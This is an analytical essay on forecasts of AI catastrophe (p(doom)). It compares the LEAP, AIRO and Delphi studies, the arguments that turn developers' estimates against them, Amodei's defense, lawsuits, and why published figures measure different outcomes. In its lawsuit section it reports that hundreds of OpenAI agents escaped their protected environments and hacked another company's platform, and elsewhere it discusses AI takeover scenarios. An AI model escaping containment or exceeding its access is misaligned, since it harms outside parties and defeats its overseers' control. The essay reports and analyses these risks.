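Rapid progress makes a catastrophe about twelve times as likely by 2030, and five times as likely by 2050 or 2100. If those were the only two possible futures, an expert who gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance would reach the middle figure for 2050:

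0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

Someone else could reach 2% by thinking that rapid progress is almost certain but not very dangerous. The overall figure would hide that difference.

The breakdown also makes part of the forecast less dependent on predicting the speed of AI progress, which Todd found forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. It has since solved one. If LEAP's experts have also underestimated progress, their overall 2% is too low, but their 5% for a world of rapid progress may still be sound. Readers who expect rapid progress can use that figure, in the bottom row.

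Experts with high and low estimates agreed that speed is dangerous because it would give governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some thought smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting first.

Conditional forecasts don't establish that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, as Alexander explains with an example from politics. Forecasters might think a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, but only because an economy that is already bad would help them win. Similarly, if AI advances rapidly, that may be partly because companies are racing and governments are ignoring the dangers. Some of the extra risk would come from those conditions and might remain if something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed progress. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore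 says its scenarios only partly identify the risk that rapid progress adds.

One remedy is to add the other circumstances as further conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to put to a panel of people, though an AI system could work through them. When the institute tested AI forecasters about a year before Alexander wrote, the forecasters were noticeably worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to study how well AI forecasters handle cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

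### How much of the danger comes from AI

LEAP also asked experts how likely a catastrophe on the same scale is from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the probability at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. The institute calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

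These shares depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in everything, so by the end of the century a catastrophe without AI would be hard to imagine. If terrorists used an AI model to help design a virus, for instance, the same deaths could count as an AI catastrophe or as a pandemic. AI's share could therefore grow without the world becoming more dangerous.

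The totals suggest that experts think AI adds danger, and aren't mainly moving old dangers into a new category. With no assumption about progress, the median expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 5% chance of AI-related catastrophe. With rapid progress, these rise to 15% and 10%. If experts were only moving old dangers into a new category, the total would have stayed at 10%. This is only a rough check, because medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other.

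### Harms that people can observe

Nobody will be able to check whether the 5% was right, so LEAP also includes questions that will have a known answer. One is about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These totals will be published, although they include fraud that has nothing to do with AI.

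Respondents also estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Both groups thought that if it happened at all, it had an even chance of happening by 2035. The experts' estimates therefore imply about a 31% chance by 2035.

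The threshold for deaths is much lower than the one for damage. A single airliner can carry more than 50 people, while $100 billion is more than half of what Hurricane Katrina cost. Forecasters who said 62% may have been thinking mostly of the deaths. Someone who heard only about the $100 billion would misunderstand what they expect.

Damage is also hard to attribute to AI. *probability of ai caused disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares forecasts from the websites Manifold and Metaculus, includes a question about whether AI will kill a million people or cause $1 trillion of damage before 2070. One reader pointed out that technology companies lost about $1 trillion in value when the Chinese AI model DeepSeek became popular, and asked whether that counted. The post replies that the question's writers probably meant something AI does more directly, but that the rules don't exclude a loss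 in market value.

Even a government order restricting an AI system can fall outside a forecast question's definition of a restriction. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

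### A ladder of losses

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which AI models forecast both catastrophes and smaller harms. It uses the four models with the highest eligible scores on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the institute, each model runs its own web searches every week, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. AIRO then takes the median, giving all four equal weight.

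On 10 September 2026, the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, with a threshold of 10% of the world's population, was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are more than double those LEAP's experts gave for a similar question. Harford later gave the 2050 figure as less than 5%. The forecasts are updated weekly, which may explain the difference.

AIRO also forecasts total harm below the level of catastrophe from several kinds of incident, such as cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics, and AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend. Harm can reach each threshold through deaths or through an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which values a death at $2.2 million, so a forecast for that threshold is not a forecast that 100,000 people will die.

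A ladder can separate people who have the same p(doom). Suppose two people both say 10%. One expects AI accidents to get steadily worse until one kills everyone. The other expects capable AI systems to behave well until they are strong enough to take over. If ten years pass with few serious accidents, the first person should become much less worried, but the second has little reason to.

More small disasters wouldn't necessarily mean a higher chance of a huge one, though. An AI-enabled cyberattack that killed thousands would show that AI can do great harm, but it might also lead to the safety rules that some of LEAP's forecasters were counting on. Someone who saw more events at AIRO's lower levels would have to judge which effect is stronger.

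AIRO combines the ladder with conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the best AI system's score on the capabilities index in six months, then how the risks would change if the score were higher or lower. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.67%. This effect is much smaller than LEAP's twelvefold difference, as one would expect, because six months of faster-than-expected progress is a far smaller change than going from an assistant to a system that can outperform the best humans at everything.

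### The MIT and Queensland study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher figures than LEAP or AIRO. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland led the study, which asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over the following five years. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

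On average, respondents gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments took no further measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. LEAP's median expert gave 0.3% for all AI-related catastrophes by the same year.

Most of the difference comes from how the studies define "catastrophic". The Delphi study set its threshold at a million deaths; LEAP's is about 830 times higher. Damage of $100 billion also qualified, so a cyberattack that bankrupted several banks could count even if it killed nobody. At AIRO's exchange rate, that much damage equals about 45,000 deaths. Harm that has no price, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy, could count too. The study first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cost more than that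 each year.

LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion makes a better comparison. The experts' answers imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, which is much closer to the Delphi figures. That is still below the 21.5%, even though LEAP's question covers everything AI might do and requires only 50 deaths, while the 21.5% is for just one of 24 risks.

Several features of the study probably explain the rest. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very worried people can pull up. If nine experts say 1% and the tenth says 91%, the average is 10% but the median is 1%. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and people who study a danger for a living tend to take it seriously. Some had volunteered through a public form. The experts were also told to assume no new safety measures, whereas LEAP's experts could assume that governments would step in. The format may also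 have mattered, because it is more natural to put five or ten points on "catastrophic" than a hundredth of a point. titotal's "1 in X" survey example shows how far a change of format can move people's answers.

The probabilities of the 18 risks can't simply be added or multiplied to get an overall figure. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their results this way, because catastrophes are likely to be connected and they never asked for a combined figure. The categories also overlap. An AI model helping someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

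The study is more useful for comparing risks and policies, which a single p(doom) doesn't allow. Experts also gave estimates for a world in which companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The chance of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 7% for competition between AI developers and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, while for environmental harm it stayed at 12%. These estimates give governments only a hint about where ordinary measures might not be enough, because the researchers deliberately left the measures vague. One expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards where another imagined strict laws.

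### The price of more detail

Detailed forecasts take time to produce. The Delphi experts had so many ratings to give that the researchers decided against splitting the 24 risks any further, and some risks received ratings from as few as 34 people. AI forecasters can produce this detail without tiring, but it still tires readers. It is also hard to share in casual conversation, such as at a house party, where people could hardly exchange six conditional probabilities each or explain which rung of a ladder they meant.

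People therefore tend to reduce detailed forecasts to single numbers. Carlsmith wrote that he didn't want to push for a specific figure, yet his summary contains the 5%, which is easier to repeat than the six steps. The Delphi study's most quotable result is that most AI risks have at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic. A reader could easily take this as support for Evan Hubinger's "above 10%", but Hubinger was talking about the death of every human. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, was more cautious. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, he told Burnham that experts thought these risks were worth paying attention to but weren't claiming they would definitely happen.

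Forecasters can also make an estimate sound more specific than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute opened its announcement of AIRO by saying that Dario Amodei had put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. As Axios reported his answer, he mentioned neither extinction nor a date.

A short answer can include some detail. "Five percent by 2050 if AI advances rapidly, one percent if it doesn't" takes a few seconds to say and shows how much the risk depends on the pace of progress. The speaker would still have to add that these are the chances of AI killing a tenth of humanity.

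## Using developers' own estimates as an argument against them

People who quote an AI developer's p(doom) against the developer often care little about how anyone arrived at the figure. They argue roughly as follows:

1. A developer says there is a probability p that its product will kill everyone.
2. Nobody may impose a risk that large on other people without their consent.
3. People have not given their consent.
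4. The developer must therefore stop.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a government can't justify a restriction with a number that people have good reason to doubt. Citing a company's own estimate partly avoids this objection, because the company can hardly complain that the estimate is baseless.

Critics can use a company's estimate against it without believing the estimate themselves. Pointing a gun at someone and pulling the trigger is reckless if you think it may be loaded, even if it turns out to be empty. Similarly, a critic who thinks the danger is imaginary can condemn the company's behavior, but has much weaker grounds for shutting the company down, because the critic doesn't believe the catastrophe will happen.

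### Planes, cars and revolvers

In a letter to the editor of The Salt Lake Tribune, *I don't want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026), Kim Johnston asks whether anyone would take a flight with a "10%-plus" chance of killing everyone aboard. The political blogger BrooklynDad_Defiant! asks the same about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (2026). In *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (2026), Winnerman compares AI to a car, which nobody would allow on the road at such odds. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, compares the risk to Russian roulette in its list of estimates.

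How large an estimate sounds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* notes that Evan Hubinger's figure is slightly lower than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs. A 10% chance sounds small for a football team reaching the playoffs but enormous for a flight crashing, because people stand to lose much more.

The plane analogy makes AI look better than it should because passengers who dislike the odds can stay at home, but nobody can opt out of human extinction. It also makes AI look worse in one way, since staying at home keeps a person safe from the crash, while one company's decision to stop building AI doesn't keep people safe from it. A closer comparison would be a plane already in the air, carrying people who never bought a ticket, with several pilots fighting over the controls. One pilot might honestly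 say that there is a 25% chance of a crash and that the chance would be higher without her.

### Coxon's charge

Jacob Coxon, 27, made the accusation from inside the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

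The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. These objections don't depend much on whether P(doom) is 5% or 25%.

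Hubinger agreed with Coxon and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (getting it to pursue the goals people intend). This admission may be more damaging than his estimate because it is about Anthropic specifically, while the estimate covered AI from all developers.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wrote that Anthropic's staff were claiming to build what they believed was a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. He doesn't share their forecast, and a day later he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI. In his view, the companies are pulling the trigger of a gun that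 they wrongly believe is loaded.

### The lawsuit

A group of nonprofits took the argument to court on 12 November 2026. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The four plaintiffs, who include the consumer group Public Citizen, want a judge in San Francisco to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

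In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs write that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human. Unlike Newport, they think the companies are right about the danger. They quote Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. They also cite Elon Musk's 2014 comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". The only percentage in their opening paragraphs is Amodei's 25%, which wasn't specifically for extinction.

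A newer admission came two days before the suit, when Anthropic warned in an amended registration statement that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company must file this statement with US regulators before selling shares to the public.

The plaintiffs use forecasts, but they begin with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their supposedly protected environments and hacked another company's platform. A judge can find that this happened without accepting anyone's p(doom). According to Swenson, the plaintiffs allege that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. The plaintiffs also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. Private plaintiffs can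 use this law only if they have lost money or property themselves. The companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment.

Relying on admissions penalizes candor. If only companies that had stated a number had to stop, any company could carry on by keeping quiet. The plaintiffs avoid this problem by suing five companies, including Meta, even though they quote its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as acknowledging only "many important concerns". Altman, who spoke freely in 2015, now declines to give a percentage. An order against all five would also partly answer the objection that if one company stops, another will take its place, although companies in China could still continue.

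### Amodei's defense

Amodei argues for building AI despite the danger in two essays. In the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He now wants companies to keep training models, but more slowly, so that safety work can keep up.

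The fuller defense is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from November. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what the models are doing, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, Russian roulette is a poor comparison, because a player can't improve the odds by being careful.

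Amodei says the theory behind Anthropic was that AI would be less dangerous with the company in the industry than without it. Anthropic would publish safety techniques for others to adopt, and its example would put pressure on competitors. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He also acknowledges that while the leading company has the most influence over the others, being ahead speeds up the whole field.

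### Why 25% can count for or against a company

Amodei's defense depends on a comparison between two conditional probabilities:

effect of the company = P(doom | the company builds AI) − P(doom | it doesn't)

Suppose a company thinks the risk of doom is 25% if it builds AI and 27% if it doesn't. By its own estimates, building AI lowers the risk by two percentage points, so it has a reason to continue. If doom means the death of all 8.3 billion people, that reduction saves 166 million lives in expectation.

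Now suppose the risk would be 20% without the company, and its entry intensifies the race and raises the risk to 25%. The company then adds five percentage points of risk, or 415 million expected deaths. In both cases its chief executive would truthfully tell an interviewer "25%", so that number alone can't settle whether the company should stop. When Amodei gave his 25% estimate in 2025, he didn't give a matching estimate for a world without Anthropic.

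The calculation can also include the tension Amodei describes between influence and speed. Suppose the risk without the company is 27%, and its good example reduces that by a fifth, to 21.6%. If the company also speeds up the field enough to raise this lower figure by a quarter, the risk returns to 27%, which cancels the benefit. Any larger effect on speed would make the company harmful on balance.

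A company can make this comparison without knowing the exact level of risk. If controlling AI turned out to be twice as easy as it thought, the risk might fall from 25% to 12.5% with the company and from 27% to 13.5% without it, so its presence would still help. Mistakes about its rivals are more serious. If the risk without the company were really 24% instead of 27%, its presence would raise the risk by one point instead of lowering it by two.

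Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks the same kind of question about AI as a whole. If an AI system could help someone design a virus that kills everyone, such a virus must be possible, and someone might invent it later without AI. Stopping AI would then only delay part of the danger. He concludes that people worried about such viruses should also be urgently concerned with public health institutions and with laws that discourage anyone from making them.

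### Consent

A company that makes the world safer may still be doing something to people without asking them. Suppose a surgeon operates on an unconscious man because a clumsier colleague would otherwise do it. This improves his chances, but if his wife is in the waiting room, the surgeon should still ask her first. Amodei's argument gives a company a reason to build AI, but the company should still seek permission when it can. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use the technology and needs more time to deliberate.

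The second premise is too strict if it forbids imposing any risk of death without consent. Drivers and pilots impose small risks on pedestrians and people living near airports without asking their permission. The premise has to be about large risks, and people will disagree about how large. Someone with an illness that AI might soon cure could reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse. Eight billion people will never all agree, so in practice consent has to mean a collective decision.

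Growiec and Prettner calculate their cutoffs for a benevolent planner who decides for everyone whether to develop transformative AI. The cutoffs give critics of the companies some support, because the planner may prefer not to develop it at all. But a single company, unlike the planner, can stop only its own development, so the right choice for the planner may not be right for the company.

People who object to companies making the choice can also want opposite remedies. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, is frustrated that a few American corporations decide who may use a technology they call dangerous. In *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026) doesn't expect AI to cause extinction, and he would have liked governments to require open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to spread power over AI more widely. Someone who does fear extinction could see this as letting many more people take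 the gamble.

### Self-interest

A company that makes money from AI is a poor judge of whether the world would be worse off without it. The difference between a 25% and a 27% chance of catastrophe is easy to get wrong, and the company profits if it errs in its own favor. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) contrasts Anthropic's "pious claims" about averting an apocalypse with its trillion-dollar share offering, which he thinks brings an apocalypse closer.

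Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. People outside the company can't tell how much evidence it would take to convince him. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz is frustrated by Amodei's confidence that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

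Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seems to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead. In the example, a company that exaggerates the danger from its rivals will overestimate the risk of a world without the company. It might put that risk at 27% when the right figure is 20%, and sincerely believe that it is making everyone safer.

### Racing

Several companies could all accept Amodei's reasoning and together produce a result none of them wants. Suppose the risk is 25% if all the leading developers keep building, 27% if the most careful one stops alone, and 5% if they all stop. The careful company has a reason to continue while the others do, since that keeps the risk 2 points lower, but getting everyone to stop would lower it by 20 points. The Next Web calls this a trap because everyone seems to believe the danger is real, but each developer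 thinks stopping would hand the lead to whoever is least worried.

Given these estimates, a company that defends itself by pointing to its rivals should also work hard for an agreement with them. Amodei has proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He admits that some of this is legally difficult. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports an antitrust suit accusing the companies of agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, so developers can be sued for slowing down together as well as for continuing.

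Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, so slowing down only in the US wouldn't be enough.

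Lifland accepts part of the argument about rivals. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei disagree mainly about whether to keep building while seeking an agreement, as Amodei would, or to stop first in the hope of getting one.

### Are the warnings promotion?

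Some people think AI companies publish alarming estimates because fear is good for business. A warning that a product could end civilization implies that the product is extremely powerful, which may interest investors. The warning may also encourage governments to pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and says Amodei's proposal to slow the "frontier" works like a moat.

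The suspicion dates back to at least 2009, when Tim Tyler wrote that "Doom sells", but the prospect of share offerings has strengthened it. Benthall observes that the September warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to go public and their products were rapidly gaining popularity. He admits that he may also benefit from the fear, because he works on tools for designing AI regulation.

The timing also fits a less cynical explanation, that people spoke up in September because recent events had sincerely frightened them. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, and Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer.

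Coxon's resignation is better evidence. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might rise in value if investors took his warning as proof of how powerful AI is. But he also accused OpenAI of irresponsibility, which suggests he wasn't trying to promote it.

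Some founders of AI companies warned about the danger before they had a company to promote. Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon in 2014, and in February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei was involved in research on AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. These dates make it unlikely that the companies invented the fear to attract investors. But the founders could sincerely believe in the danger and still choose to publicize it when doing so is most useful to them.

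Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher whom Newport quotes, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. This could mean that people become more worried as they learn more about the technology. But senior employees are likely to own more shares, so someone who thinks the warnings are promotion would expect the same pattern.

Anthropic's registration statement is only weak evidence that the company is boasting about its power or that its executives are deeply worried. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* describes more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". US law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, and lawyers tend to list even remote ones because shareholders may sue over omissions.

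The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, writes in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that AI companies are flawed messengers whom people can reasonably accuse of marketing, shifting blame and trying to shape regulation in their own favor. He still takes the danger seriously and thinks the public should listen to the companies' warnings. A tobacco company that admitted its cigarettes caused cancer would deserve attention even if it had a commercial reason for the admission.

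Critics can't dismiss a developer's estimate as promotion and also use it as an admission of danger. If Amodei doesn't believe his 25% estimate, he isn't knowingly gambling with people's lives, and the estimate gives no reason to think the danger is real. If he does believe it, it isn't a sales trick. A critic who doesn't know which is true can still say the company is doing something wrong, either by frightening people for money or by taking a risk it believes is enormous. But a court would treat these wrongs differently. It could order a company that had misled investors to compensate them, and the company could go on building AI.

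## Do the published figures answer the same question?

When Evan Hubinger's post made the news in September 2026, Axios listed his estimate of more than 10% alongside Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20% and Dario Amodei's 25%. Amodei gave the highest number but could easily be the least worried of the four, since his figure was for things going "really, really badly", which can cover far more than extinction, and Hubinger's covers only ten years.

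P(doom) estimates can differ in the outcome, the deadline, the conditions the speaker assumes, how the speaker expects society to respond, and whether the speaker has allowed for other people's opinions. Any of these can change the number a lot even when the speaker's beliefs stay the same.

### One set of beliefs, three numbers

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2036. If they do, she thinks there is a 40% chance that it takes over, and if it takes over, a 50% chance that everyone dies. Leaving aside any superintelligence that arrives later, she could give all of these answers:

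| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is superintelligence to cause extinction? | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 10% |
| How likely is it to take over? | 0.5 × 0.4 | 20% |
| If somebody builds it, how likely is extinction? | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |
| If somebody builds it, how likely is a takeover? | 0.4 | 40% |

Three interviewers could correctly report one forecaster's p(doom) as 10%, 20% and 40% if they asked her different questions. She could also give 20% as both the overall chance of an AI takeover by 2036 and the chance of human extinction if somebody builds superintelligence. If she then halved her estimate of the chance that somebody builds it by 2036, the first figure would fall to 10% while the second stayed at 20%.

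### The outcome

Paul Christiano has published separate figures for several bad outcomes, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* presents them as diagrams. He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that AI builds later |
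| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from the other deaths, 15% from other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%. He puts the chance of both at only 11%, because he thinks most people could well survive a takeover and that a war or terrorism could kill most people without one.

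Wikipedia's table lists him at 50%, which is roughly his figure for an irreversibly damaged future. In March 2023, about six weeks before he published the breakdown, the Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed him at 10–20%. The two figures probably describe different outcomes, so the gap between them isn't good evidence that he became far more worried that spring. The same post lists Holden Karnofsky at 50%, with the warning that his figure answers "a somewhat related question".

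Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has also given figures for more than one outcome. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he considers the first AI systems that humans would have no plausible chance of stopping. He thinks there is a 20% chance that these systems will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values. His total for both outcomes is therefore

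0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%

Both men consider the broad outcome a little more than twice as likely as the narrow one. The choice of outcome affects Vitalik Buterin's estimate much less. He has given about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050.

Technical terms also vary in meaning. Gowers uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also count permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. They call a disaster "catastrophic" if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but humanity can eventually recover.

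### The deadline

Publications have attached Hinton's 10% to 20% to different events. TechSpot quotes him giving those odds that AI systems "will take over", with no deadline. The Conversation applies the range to human extinction within three decades. *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, quotes him saying he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. These statements are compatible only because Hinton isn't claiming much precision. According to Harford, he called 10% "not unreasonable" in a recent BBC interview and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

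More examples appear on the If Anyone Builds It web page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% over "an undefined time period". An interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100, and she said about 20%, off the top of her head.

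Krakovna's answer is about her own death. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might kill her, but if AI killed everyone in 2095, she would probably already have died of something else.

Even if she had been talking about extinction, it would be hard to compare her answer with Hubinger's. She gave it in 2023, so it covers about 77 years. If the risk were the same every year, 20% over that period would mean a risk per decade of

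1 − 0.8^(10/77) ≈ 2.9%

Hubinger's "above 10%" would then be more than three times as high, even though it is the smaller number. But few people think the risk is the same every year. Many expect most of the danger to come around the time somebody builds superintelligence. If Krakovna expected nearly all of her 20% risk to fall within ten years, she would be about as worried as Hubinger, or more so. Nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing when she expects the danger to come.

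### The conditions

Geoffrey Irving, who was the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems" at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). That sounds like an overall estimate, which would allow for the chance that nobody builds such systems. Wikipedia's table instead cites one of his posts on X, and a footnote there limits the 50% to a future in which somebody creates superintelligence.

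The difference is small for Irving, who told 80,000 Hours that he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years. If he gave it a 90% chance of ever arriving, a conditional estimate of 50% would become 45% overall. Someone else might agree with him about how dangerous superintelligence is but think there is only a 20% chance that anyone will build it. That person's overall estimate would be 10%.

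Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, in 2023 put the probability "that it turns out catastrophic" at around 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else, such as the chance that humanity would fend off the attack.

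If Bengio's whole 20% comes from human-level AI arriving within the decade, his estimate on the condition that it arrives is 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 40%, which is fairly close to Irving's 50%. The comparison is still loose, because Bengio was talking about catastrophe after human-level AI, and Irving about everyone dying after superintelligence.

### The response

Christiano gives a 15% chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build, assuming people make realistic efforts to prevent one. If they made no effort, he would put it at about 50%, though he thinks "no effort" is hard to define. Scott Alexander's estimate is 20% if companies work on safety as much as they do now, and 50% if they do only what normal corporate incentives encourage.

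Max Tegmark's estimate of over 90% assumed no further regulation, but lists show it alongside estimates from people who expect governments and companies to respond. It would be fairer to compare it with Christiano's 50% than with his 15%. Wikipedia's table also includes the founder of the speech-generation website 15.ai, who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1% because they expect humanity will always find ways to intervene. The founder might agree with Tegmark about what would happen if nobody intervened.

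People who give the same number can also disagree about whether the world could prevent a catastrophe. The page from If Anyone Builds It distinguishes between people who think the world mostly can't prevent one and people who think it can but won't.

Suppose a man thinks doom is 80% likely with or without an international treaty. A woman thinks it is 90% likely without a treaty and 5% likely with one, and she gives the treaty a 12% chance. Her overall estimate is

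0.12 × 5% + 0.88 × 90% ≈ 80%

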